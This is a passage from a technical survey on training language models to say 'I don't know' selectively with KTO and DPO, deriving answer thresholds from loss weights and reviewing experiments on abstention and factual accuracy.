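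The other risk comes from the task itself. Razin and colleagues prove that extra training examples can make the probability of a preferred response fall further, including when that response is the worse one on other prompts. Any data set that teaches selective abstention must include "I don't know" as both the preferred and the worse response, because otherwise the model would never see a needless abstention marked as worse than an answer.

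Razin and colleagues list KTO among the methods to study in future work, so their experiments don't directly test the argument from KTO's separate weights or show whether displacement occurs with KTO in practice.

### Whether the reference point can stop blanket abstention

Ethayarajh and colleagues give an intuitive reason why it might. If training bluntly raises the probability of a desirable response, the KL term rises too and the value does not improve, so the model must learn when and why the response is desirable. For abstention, this would mean that making "I don't know" more likely on every question does not help, and the model has to learn which questions call for it.

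The gradient does not support that conclusion. Training treats *z₀* as a constant, so a rise in *z₀* only changes the weights on the labelled examples and never produces a step that lowers *z₀*. A desirable "I don't know" always produces a step towards "I don't know", whatever the value of *z₀*.

A model with only two possible responses makes the point exactly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) works out KTO for such a model when the reference model gives each response a probability of one half. If *p* is now the probability of "I don't know", then

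r − z₀ = (1 − p) log [p / (1 − p)].

This distance is 0.22 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.05 at *p* = 0.99, and it never exceeds about 0.28. Ethayarajh and colleagues are therefore right that the value stops improving. But the logistic function is steepest at zero, so with β = 1 the gradient weight stays between 0.245 and 0.25 as *p* rises from one half towards 1. The steps become small only because ∇log π(y|x) shrinks when a response is almost certain, and by then the model abstains on nearly everything.

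"I don't know" also causes a problem for the estimate from mismatched pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the original pairs because those responses are often deliberately very good or very bad and have extreme implied rewards. Pairing a response with a different question normally solves this, since "Paris" is an odd reply to a football question. But "I don't know" fits every question. If neighbouring examples in a batch both have it as their response, the mismatched pair is identical to a real training example.

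If every response in a batch is "I don't know", shifting the responses changes nothing, so the reference point is the average implied reward of the examples, if that average is positive. Each abstention is then near the steepest part of the curve, so its weight stays close to the maximum however much training has already raised the probability of abstaining.

The KL estimate can still indicate whether abstention is selective. Suppose the implied reward of "I don't know" is 2 on unknown questions and −2 on known ones. If the mismatched abstentions are split evenly between the two kinds of question, their average reward is 0. If the implied reward is 2 on every question, the average is 2. A developer who watches the logged KL value might therefore notice blanket abstention, but the loss does not correct it.

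In the two-question example, raising the reference point from 0 to 1.43 roughly triples both weights on "I don't know". This helps on the France question, where that answer is labelled undesirable. If the developer had omitted that label and *z₀* were still 1.43, the larger weight would apply only to the example that raises abstention. Raising the reference point also halves the weight on restoring "Paris", so it can make blanket abstention worse.

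In KTO, the direct way to discourage needless abstentions is therefore to label them undesirable. Desirable labels on correct answers can also help, because probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of "Paris" lowers that of other responses. But "I don't know" need not be one of the responses that lose probability, and what the model learns on one question may not carry over to another. In DPO, the equivalent safeguard is a pair that ranks a correct answer above "I don't know" on a question the model can answer.

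### The answer threshold that KTO's weights imply

KTO's weights also determine the penalty for wrong answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not derive an answer threshold from these weights, but one follows from the algebra in their proof about contradictory feedback. They did not test the threshold derived below, which is an inference from the loss.

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*. The developer labels correct answers desirable and wrong ones undesirable, and leaves abstentions unlabelled. Treat all answers to the question as a single action, "answer", with one implied reward *r*, and let t = β(r − z₀). The expected loss is

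p λ_D [1 − σ(t)] + (1 − p) λ_U σ(t).

Collecting the terms in σ(t) gives

p λ_D + [(1 − p) λ_U − p λ_D] σ(t).

Training makes answering more likely if the bracket is negative, which means that p λ_D > (1 − p) λ_U. Solving for *p* gives

p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U).

This is the earlier threshold L/(1 + L) with L = λ_U/λ_D. With the default weights it is 1/2, the same as in a test that deducts one point for an error. Making λ_U three times λ_D raises the threshold to 3/4. The reference point drops out of the formula, so the threshold does not depend on how well the batch estimates that point.

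The threshold depends on simplifying assumptions. Real answers are different strings, and training can raise the probability of "Wout Weghorst" while lowering that of "Virgil van Dijk". Their gradient weights are close to equal only while both implied rewards are near the reference point, so the threshold best describes early training. Labeling "I don't know" as desirable adds pressure to abstain and raises the effective threshold, while labeling it as undesirable lowers it. When training makes answers less likely, some of the probability may go to vague replies or other names instead of an abstention.

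Even as a rough guide, the formula reveals a conflict with the usual advice on weights. For data with *n_D* desirable and *n_U* undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. The aim is to stop the more common label from dominating. But when the examples are a model's own answers, the ratio of the labels reflects how often the model is right, and balancing them moves the threshold:

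| Correct to wrong answers in the data | λ_D / λ_U under the rule | Implied answer threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 10 | 10 to 15 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| 1 to 4 | 4 to 6 | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.73 to 0.80 |

At the lower end of the recommended range, the threshold equals the share of correct answers in the data. A model that gets 20% of answers right would learn to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 20%, while a model that gets 80% right would need a chance above 80%. But the penalty for an error should depend on the harm it does, which is the same for both models.

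With one correct answer for every four wrong ones, a threshold of 1/2 requires equal weights, which give a ratio of 1/4 in the recommended formula. A threshold of 3/4 requires a ratio of 1/12. Both ratios are well below the advised minimum of 1.

The manual for Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, repeats the advice with a slightly narrower range. It recommends giving more weight to the less common label until the ratio is between 1:1 and 4:3. With one correct answer for every four wrong ones, that implies a threshold of 0.16 to 0.20. A developer who followed the manual on a set of hard factual questions could unintentionally train a model to guess.

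Ethayarajh and colleagues found their range by experiment. They suggest that it works because producing good outputs matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks. For tasks where avoiding harm matters more, such as preventing toxic text, they say a ratio below 1 may work better. Abstention seems to be one of these tasks whenever a wrong answer is worse than a withheld one. The argument by Kalai and colleagues implies that weights tuned to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining are a poor guide to how much worse a wrong answer is.

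### How the losses handle contradictory feedback

The proof that supplies this algebra, Theorem 4.3 in the KTO paper, concerns data that rank the same two responses both ways. Suppose that a share *p* of the pairs, more than half, prefer response *a* to response *b*, and the rest prefer *b* to *a*. Setting the derivative of the average DPO loss to zero gives

π(a|x) / π(b|x) = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β) × π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x).

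At its optimum, DPO therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of *a* over *b* by a fixed factor. If the reference model favours *b* strongly enough, the trained model will still produce *b* more often, even though *a* is preferred in most of the data. With λ_D = λ_U, KTO instead reaches its optimum when the model always produces *a*.

Abstention data can contain this kind of contradiction if we again treat all answers to a question as a single action. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. A developer builds 40% of the pairs with a correct answer ranked above "I don't know" and 60% with "I don't know" ranked above a wrong answer, so most pairs favour abstaining. Suppose also that the reference model abstains 1% of the time.

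With β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of abstaining by 1.5^10, or about 58. Initial odds of 1 to 99 become 0.58 to 1, so the trained model still answers about 63% of the time. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 3,300, and the model abstains 97% of the time. A model at the optimum of KTO with equal weights would abstain every time.

This favours KTO for models that almost never abstain before training, but the case is simplified. It assumes that training reaches the optimum, although KTO's weights shrink as implied rewards become extreme. It also leaves out the possibility that the model can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, which would mean that the pairs do not truly contradict each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to do better where preference data have little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit.

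### The general results for KTO

The 2024 experiments that established KTO tested general assistant behaviour and did not measure abstention. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models of about 1 to 30 billion parameters on three public preference data sets, splitting each pair into one desirable and one undesirable response. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' replies against the responses that would have served as SFT targets. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

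After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every scale. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on the three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the difference was not significant on the Pythia models. Ethayarajh and colleagues admit that their splitting of preference pairs was naive, because the better of two bad responses was still labeled "desirable".

They also removed up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama 7B and raised λ_D to about 13 to compensate, following the balancing rule. KTO still outperformed DPO, which is good evidence that it doesn't need matched pairs. If the examples had been correct and wrong answers to factual questions, weights of 13.33 and 1 would have implied an answer threshold of 0.07.

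In another test, Mistral 7B trained with KTO on only one response per prompt beat the SFT targets 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, but KTO used 72% less data. In a separate human evaluation, KTO trained on all the responses scored 72.9%, against 62.1% for DPO.

Changes to the loss mostly made results worse. The standard loss scored 53.5% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 52.6% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Fixing the reference point at zero lowered these scores to 49.5% and 49.0%. Replacing the S-shaped value function with one shaped like DPO's, which puts more weight on badly ranked examples, lowered them to 42.5% and 43.2%. A straight-line value function lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score to 6.1%.

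KTO did less well in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), where it produced only about half of DPO's improvement in win rate on Anthropic-HH, a data set of human preferences about assistant replies. That paper proposes training the implied reward as a classifier of good and bad responses, with a different reference value. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) notes that the resulting loss is provably an upper bound on the DPO loss, so reducing it limits how large the DPO loss can be, even without pairs. KTO lacks that guarantee, though a bound on a training loss is only weak evidence of the quality of replies.

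D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested a reference point of zero more directly. Their APO-zero loss for pairs raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, measuring both changes from the starting model instead of from a KL estimate. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 32,000 pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had revised the model's own replies, and compared APO-zero with a version of KTO for pairs. On a benchmark of hard questions, the best APO-zero checkpoint gained 7.65 percentage points and the best KTO checkpoint gained 2.15. When the pairs instead ranked GPT-4 Turbo's independent replies above the model's own, scores fell by 1.20 points under KTO and 1.70 under APO-zero.

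Hugging Face's KTO software also offers an unpaired version of APO-zero for single labelled responses. It applies the two terms of the APO-zero loss separately, which is the same as KTO with equal weights and the reference point *z₀* fixed at zero, apart from a constant. In the ablation by Ethayarajh and colleagues, that version scored about four points lower than standard KTO, but the paired APO-zero loss beat the paired version of KTO on the revised replies. The benefit of estimating *z₀* therefore appears to depend on the data and the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues also allow *z₀* to be set to zero when SFT on the desirable responses comes first, because the KL estimate then approaches zero quickly.

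A developer training for abstention still has a reason to consider the unpaired APO-zero loss. Because its reference point is fixed, the weight on each "I don't know" no longer depends on how many other abstentions are in its batch. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues caution that, for both losses, whether a response is desirable depends on the model. Raising the probability of a response that is worse than what the model would already produce can damage the model. "I don't know" is such a response on any question the model has since learned to answer.

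## Experiments with preference pairs

The DPO loss should reduce needless abstention if the data contain pairs that rank an answer above "I don't know". Experiments mostly support this, though some of the answers that replace abstentions are wrong. In two of the studies below, models trained with DPO and no SFT term in the loss hardly abstained at all.

### Ranking responses by how much of them is true

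The earliest work used DPO to reduce false claims and did not teach abstention. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and Llama 2 models to write biographies and answer medical questions. They sampled several responses to each prompt, scored the responses for truthfulness, and made a preference pair from every two with different scores.

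They computed the score in two ways. In the first, GPT-3.5 split a response into single claims, and a small model checked each one against Wikipedia. The score was the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The second way needed no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and had a model answer it 20 times. The model's confidence in the claim was the share of answers that matched the most common one.

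Tian and colleagues ran SFT on the sampled responses first and DPO second. They also tested the SFT model, so the effect of DPO is easy to read off. These are the average numbers of claims per biography:

| Model | Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 1 7B | SFT | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Llama 1 7B | SFT, then DPO on Wikipedia scores | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 1 7B | SFT, then DPO on confidence scores | 10.6 | 2.9 |
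| Llama 2 7B | SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | SFT, then DPO on Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | SFT, then DPO on confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 |

The Wikipedia scores worked better, giving fewer wrong claims and more correct ones. Human checkers confirmed the gain on Llama 1 biographies, rating 58% of claims accurate after SFT and 85% after DPO. Using confidence scores removed three quarters of the wrong claims from the Llama 1 biographies, but also 23% of the correct ones. On medical questions, using confidence scores slightly increased the number of wrong claims, from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

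A model can raise its share of true claims by leaving out the doubtful ones. This resembles abstention, except that the reader never learns that anything is missing. The score is also undefined for a plain "I don't know", which has zero supported claims out of zero.

FLAME (Lin and colleagues, 2024) also ranks responses by factual precision. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a multi-stage process with separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions. Like the method of Tian and colleagues, FLAME is designed to improve answers and does not teach a model when to abstain.

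### Making "I don't know" one side of the pair

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, included abstentions in the preference pairs. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat each TriviaQA question ten times and counted the question as known only if all ten answers were right. They then used SFT on half of the questions to train the model to answer the known ones with one of its own correct answers and the others with a fixed abstention sentence.

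They then sampled answers from this SFT model on the other half and built preference pairs. They ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" if the question was known, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer the model had given if it was unknown. The lower-ranked response was therefore often a mistake the model really makes, so it was worth training against.

Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is very strict. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of at least one wrong answer in ten attempts, and the training data will then favour abstaining. By the threshold formula, abstaining on such a question is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than nine times the reward for a correct one.

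After training, the model either answered correctly or rightly abstained on up to 79% of the test questions. Cheng and colleagues found that SFT made the model abstain too often, and that methods that learn from ranked responses, such as DPO, reduced this problem. They also trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to pick the best of ten sampled responses. Separately, they used it to train the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples new responses during training.

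Another of their variants uses ten cut-offs instead of one. They built a data set for each cut-off, wrote the matching confidence level into the prompt, and ran SFT on all the sets together. A user can then make the model abstain more or less often by changing the confidence level in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues similarly want benchmarks to state a threshold.

*Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), which ranks correct answers, abstentions and errors. A single SFT target cannot express this three-way ranking.

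If "I don't know" is the better response in every preference pair, a model can trivially satisfy all the pairs by always abstaining. If it is always the worse response, the model can satisfy them by never abstaining.

### Sorting questions by what the model and its documents contain

Many products search for documents before they answer, so a model may be able to answer a question that it could not answer from memory. RLKF and the work of Cheng and colleagues consider only the model's own knowledge. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, sorted questions four ways and gave each group its own pairs:

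| Model knows the answer | Documents contain it | Better response | Worse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer given with the documents |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with and without the documents |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with and without the documents; the correct answer |

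To test whether the model could answer a question unaided, the researchers sampled answers without giving it any documents. They used GPT-4o to check whether the documents contained the answer. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 93 of 100 test cases, compared with 76 for simple text matching.

The last row of the table is odd because it ranks "I don't know" above a correct answer. Sun and colleagues reason that rewarding a correct answer without support would encourage speculation. Yang and colleagues likewise gave a correct answer to an unknown question a value of 0.

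The main baseline was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle irrelevant documents. It never abstained when tested on 3,000 questions from three public data sets, with three Wikipedia passages per question. Neither the model nor the passages contained the answer to about 34% of these questions.

The recall and precision figures that Sun and colleagues publish imply that their method reduced wrong answers from 54% of all questions to 22%. Correct answers fell much less, from 46% to 42%, and the model abstained on the remaining 36%. It over-abstained, declining about 21% of the questions that Sun and colleagues had classified as answerable.

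Results on two other models were similar. For Llama 2 13B, wrong answers fell from 48% to 26% and correct ones from 52% to 49%. For Llama 3 8B, wrong answers fell from 53% to 22%, while correct ones rose from 43% to 46%. In all these figures, a correct answer counts as wrong if the model was not expected to answer the question, so they slightly understate how often the models were right.

### What happens when one direction dominates

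Sun and colleagues also varied the share of training examples in which "I don't know" was the preferred response. The table gives the outcomes for Llama 2 7B, again calculated from the published rates.

| Share of examples preferring "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 48.2% | 51.8% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 51.8% |
| 30% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 86.6% | 46.1% |
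| 50% | 46.9% | 34.5% | 18.6% | 81.4% | 42.4% |
| 70% | 41.9% | 22.1% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 34.5% |
| 90% | 28.6% | 24.3% | 47.1% | 52.9% | 46.0% |

From 10% to 50%, the model gave fewer wrong answers and almost as many correct ones. From 50% to 70%, it gave about 5 fewer correct answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is still a good trade for most purposes.

Going from 70% to 90% brought no benefit. Coverage fell by another 11 points, yet the model gave slightly more wrong answers and a third fewer correct ones. It abstained on unanswerable questions about as often as at 70%, so nearly all the additional abstentions were on questions it should have answered. Because an answer was preferred in only a tenth of the examples, the model presumably also had too little practice at answering from documents.

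When Sun and colleagues removed every question that neither the model nor the documents could answer, the trained model never abstained.

The earlier result on contradictory feedback suggests why the share of pairs that favor abstaining matters so much. If a model could not tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, then at β = 0.1 a share of 0.7 would multiply the reference model's odds of abstaining by about 4,800, and a share of 0.4 would cut them to less than a fiftieth. Real models can often tell the two kinds apart, and Sun and colleagues added other terms to the loss, so they measured a much smaller effect.

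The choice of worse responses also affects coverage. When Sun and colleagues removed the model's wrong answers from the pairs, the share of questions the model declined fell from 36% to 16%, and wrong answers rose from 22% to 39%. For unanswerable questions, the remaining pairs ranked "I don't know" above the correct answer, which the model did not know and so was unlikely to produce anyway.

The results above came from training on 5,000 pairs. With 10,000 pairs of the same kind, the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or rightly abstained dropped from 64% to 56%. Sun and colleagues suspect that noise in the additional pairs caused the drop.

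### Separating DPO from the SFT around it

Most of these methods combine DPO with SFT, either as an earlier stage or as an extra term in the loss, so a gain over the untrained model could come from SFT or from DPO. Cheng and colleagues compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, but they used the whole data set for SFT in the first case, and half for SFT and half for preference pairs in the second. They also added an SFT term to the DPO loss, because they found that without it the model sometimes couldn't produce the abstention sentence correctly.

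Sun and colleagues separated the two more fully by removing each term of the loss in turn and by training a model with SFT alone on the same questions. Their loss has a third term, which trains the model to classify questions into the four groups, but removing it changed little.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training on abstention | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0% |
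| SFT alone | 24.6% | 11.1% | 64.3% |
| SFT alone, with three examples in the prompt | 41.5% | 29.9% | 28.6% |
| Full method without the SFT term | 35.9% | 62.5% | 1.6% |
| Full method | 41.9% | 22.1% | 36.0% |

SFT taught the model to abstain, but it abstained far too often. Adding DPO reduced abstentions by 28 per 100 questions. Correct answers rose by 17 and wrong answers by 11, so about 61% of the additional answers were correct.

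Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty L for a wrong answer. The full method scores 41.9 − 22.1L per 100 questions, and SFT alone scores 24.6 − 11.1L. The full method scores higher until L reaches about 1.6, after which the overcautious SFT model does better. Once L exceeds about 2.2, a model that always abstained would beat both.

The results with three examples in the prompt complicate the case for DPO. Given two answered questions and one abstention as examples, the SFT model gave about as many correct answers as the full method, but 8 more wrong ones per 100 questions. A large part of SFT's over-abstention therefore went away without preference training.

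DPO without the SFT term did worse than no training, giving fewer correct answers and more wrong ones. Sun and colleagues observed that DPO mostly lowered the probability of the worse response and did little to raise that of the better one. This fits the likelihood displacement described earlier, though they did not test for it directly.

In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. They used clear pictures of obscure subjects so that failures would reflect missing knowledge rather than misread images. They sampled ten answers per question from LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and counted a question as known if at least seven were right. The pairs favored answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones. For each unknown question, the worse response was the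 model's most confident wrong answer.

They trained the model with SFT and then with one of three preference losses: DPO, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), or Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO). CPO uses no reference model, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version on a test set where 40% of the questions were unknown. The right half shows results with a prompt that invited the model to abstain and gave two examples.

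| Training | Correct, plain prompt | Rightly abstained, plain prompt | Correct, prompt with examples | Rightly abstained, prompt with examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 45.5% | 12.4% |
| SFT | 34.4% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 36.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% |
| SFT, then CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 42.8% | 24.5% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 40.0% | 26.5% |

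After SFT with the plain prompt, the model abstained on about four in five unknown questions (32.7 out of 40). After DPO, it abstained on about one in seven. DPO restored the correct answers that SFT had suppressed and added others, but it also undid most of the abstention. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with rightful abstentions falling from 39.1% to 6.7%.

Song and colleagues conclude that preference methods strike a better balance than SFT. Their plain-prompt results don't support this. On their main measure, which counts correct answers and correct abstentions equally, SFT scored 67.1% and DPO 57.4%. The improvement they highlight, from 57.9% to 67.3%, came from CPO with examples in the prompt. On the larger model, the results with examples in the prompt do favour their conclusion. SFT scored 67.3%, slightly less than the untrained model's 69.4%, while DPO reached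 71.1% and ORPO 76.6%.

Two differences from Sun and colleagues' work could explain why DPO reduced abstention so much in Song and colleagues' experiments. Song and colleagues used a DPO loss without an SFT term, and only about 40% of their pairs preferred "I don't know", compared with 70% in Sun and colleagues' best mix. They did not vary the two separately, so it is unclear which mattered more.

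Song and colleagues don't split the remaining questions into wrong answers and needless abstentions, so readers can't calculate coverage or selective risk. They also tested the models on blurred photographs and medical images, treating every question as one the model should decline. The best scores, 95.6% for SFT on the photographs and 93.9% for CPO on the medical images, are hard to interpret because a model that always abstained would score 100%. DPO did worse than prompting alone on both sets.

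They measured the average log-probability per token of "I don't know" to find out whether the ORPO model had learned more than a stock phrase. After training it was −0.63 on unknown questions and −0.76 on known ones, compared with −0.80 and −0.88 before. They take this as proof that the model recognizes the limits of its knowledge. However, the gap between unknown and known questions widened only from 0.08 to 0.13, and the phrase became more likely on the known questions too.

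### Legal questions with the wrong document

*Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (Maniyar, Singh and Reddy, 2026) reports the most dramatic figures, on the easiest task. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy trained Llama 3.2 1B on 1,918 questions about Australian law. Each question appeared twice with the same two responses, the correct answer and a sentence declaring the context insufficient. The correct answer ranked higher when the question came with the right document, and the other response ranked higher when it came with a random document from another case.

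In these pairs, the question and both responses stay the same, so the model can tell which response is better only by reading the document. The baseline was the untrained model, instructed to abstain if the context was insufficient.

| Document supplied | Abstained before DPO | Abstained after DPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right one | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| Unrelated one | 87.3% | 99.3% |

DPO improved both answering and abstaining here, more cleanly than in any of the studies on a model's own knowledge. But an unrelated court case is easy to recognize as irrelevant. In real use, a search is more likely to return a passage on the right subject that lacks the decisive fact, which the random documents don't test.

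The measurements are also limited. The test set had 150 questions, and 1.5% of 150 is 2.25, which is not a whole number of questions. Maniyar and colleagues measured answer quality by similarity to a reference text, which rose from 0.853 to 0.907, but did not report what share of answers were wrong. They also did not train a model with SFT on the same data for comparison, so the gain may not be specific to DPO.

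One test removed the instruction to see whether it had caused the initial caution. The untrained model then almost always answered when it had the right document. With an unrelated document, it gave something other than the set sentence 79% of the time, but typical outputs included statements that the context did not provide the details. Such statements are also abstentions, so counting only the set sentence overstates how often an untrained model tries to answer.

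### Several training routes in one contest entry

The KDD Cup entry by Xia and colleagues comes closest to an externally scored test, because the organizers ran the final evaluation. The team tried SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.2's vision model. The team came first in one of the three tasks and second in the other two.

The result is weak evidence about DPO in particular, because Xia and colleagues do not give separate scores for the three routes, and the final system combined several trained versions with a good deal of work on search. They describe the training for abstention as "tricky and highly unstable", and they chose from a pool of models saved from many runs.

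Choosing among the trained models was also difficult. The researchers tried picking the best model for each subject, or declining every question on a subject where no model earned a positive score. But elaborate combinations that brought large gains on their own validation questions failed in the online evaluation, so they submitted a simpler version. Picking the best of many unstable runs can therefore inflate a single published result for abstention training.

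Their local judge was another source of error. They chose a GPT-4o-mini prompt that matched the contest's scoring. That scoring was much stricter than human judgement and often marked good answers as wrong. Such a judge would cause some answerable questions to be labelled unanswerable, and training on these labels would teach the model to abstain on those questions.

### Factuality-aware DPO as a contrast

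Chaduvula and colleagues also tried to reduce false claims without teaching abstention. Their method, factuality-aware DPO (F-DPO), starts from about 80,000 general preference pairs, in which human and model judges sometimes preferred a fluent but false response to a plainer, true one. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred response was hallucinated and the other was factual, the researchers swapped their preference labels.

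They also changed the loss for pairs with a factual better response and a hallucinated worse one. If *m* is the gap between the two implied rewards, the loss for these pairs is

−log σ(β(m − λ)),

with λ = 100 in the main experiments. At the common setting of β = 0.1, the gradient weight on such a pair (leaving out the factor β) starts at almost 1, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO, and falls to 0.5 only when the gap reaches 100. Training therefore keeps pushing on these pairs long after ordinary DPO would have eased off.

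The F-DPO experiments used seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and 45,000 preference pairs, including some with deliberately inserted falsehoods. Ordinary DPO on the same data raised the share of hallucinated responses in five of the seven models. F-DPO brought the share below its starting level in six, most notably in Qwen3 8B, where it fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. In Gemma 2 2B, the share rose from 9.8% to 11.6%, although the abstract describes the improvement as consistent.

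GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases. The gains were also much less consistent on AlpacaEval, an outside set of 805 prompts, where the rate for Qwen3 8B rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. But Qwen2.5 14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which didn't need a model to grade them. SFT on factual responses lowered that score to 39.3%, so in this case the benefit came from the preference training.

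None of this shows whether the models learned to abstain, and the labelling may even have discouraged it. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to mark a response as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or missing critical facts, so an honest "I don't know" would probably get the same label as a made-up answer. If the two were paired, F-DPO would treat them like any ordinary preference pair and keep the original judges' preference.

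## Experiments with good-or-bad labels

Like F-DPO, most KTO experiments on factual questions aim to make answers more accurate and do not measure abstention. Training a model to answer accurately can conflict with training it to abstain. In the most detailed of these studies, the scoring rule counts "I don't know" as a bad response to every question.

### How FactAlign turns claims into labels

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, used KTO to train models that write long answers to open questions, such as a request for details about the Hague Conventions. Long answers usually mix true and false claims, so the method checks each claim separately:

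1. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits the response into single claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a search query for the claim.
3. A search program finds the three best-matching passages in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021. A second search can follow.
4. GPT-3.5 Turbo decides whether the passages support the claim.

A true claim that Wikipedia lacks therefore gets the same mark as an invention.

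Precision is the share of claims that the passages support. A model could reach perfect precision by making one safe claim, so Huang and Chen combine precision with recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by 100, up to a maximum of 1. The combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

(The formula for recall in the paper counts all claims, but the published scores fit only if recall counts supported ones.) A response is desirable if its F1 is above 0.75 and undesirable otherwise. Three invented responses show what this cut-off favours:

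| Response | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | F1 | Label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Short and fully accurate | 50 | 0 | 0.67 | Undesirable |
| Long with many errors | 100 | 60 | 0.77 | Desirable |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undesirable |

A response needs more than 60 claims to count as desirable, even if it contains no errors. A response with no claims scores zero by definition, so abstention always counts as undesirable, whatever the model knows. Becker and colleagues used the opposite convention and counted an abstention as fully supported.

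### Why single labels extend to sentences

A label on a whole response does not show which parts of it were right. Suppose a biography begins "Wout Weghorst is a Dutch footballer. He was born in Amsterdam." The first sentence is true and the second is false, since he was born in Borne, but KTO would make both more likely or both less likely, depending on the label.

Huang and Chen therefore added a sentence-level loss, which they call fKTO. It treats each sentence as a response, and the question plus all the earlier sentences as the prompt. A sentence is desirable only if the passages support every claim in it. The total loss is

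L = L_KTO + 2 × L_fKTO,

where L_fKTO is the average over the sentences of a response. Huang and Chen set β to 0.5 for sentences and 0.1 for whole responses, because a sentence has fewer tokens and its implied reward is usually smaller.

KTO can use the sentence labels as they are, but DPO is harder to extend in this way because it needs two responses to the same prompt. Two sampled biographies of Weghorst will usually differ from the first sentence on, so their second sentences follow different text and don't form a proper pair. To get proper pairs, a developer would have to stop after each sentence, sample several continuations from that point, and find a better and a worse one.

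The sentence labels don't help with abstention either. A sentence such as "I don't know anything about his childhood" may contain no claim to check, which leaves its precision undefined. A developer who wanted a model to produce such sentences in the middle of a long answer would need a separate rule for them.

### More correct claims, and often more false ones

Huang and Chen first gave Gemma 2B ordinary SFT on chat data, then trained it with KTO on a mixture of general preference data, split into single labelled responses, and their own factuality data. For the factuality data, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 30 questions on each of 38 topics, the model answered them, and the checker labelled the answers. They repeated this for three rounds, adding new questions and fresh answers from the latest model each time, so the training was partly on-policy. They also applied the method to Phi-3 Mini and Llama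 3 8B, whose developers had already trained them as assistants.

The table shows the results on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. The claim counts are estimates, equal to the average number of claims per answer times the average precision.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2B, before | 61.7% | 77.4% | 52 | 15 |
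| Gemma 2B, after | 86.5% | 79.6% | 108 | 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini, before | 66.9% | 74.4% | 61 | 21 |
| Phi-3 Mini, after | 82.3% | 78.3% | 84 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 80.0% | 71.9% | 87 | 34 |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 87.3% | 78.5% | 104 | 29 |

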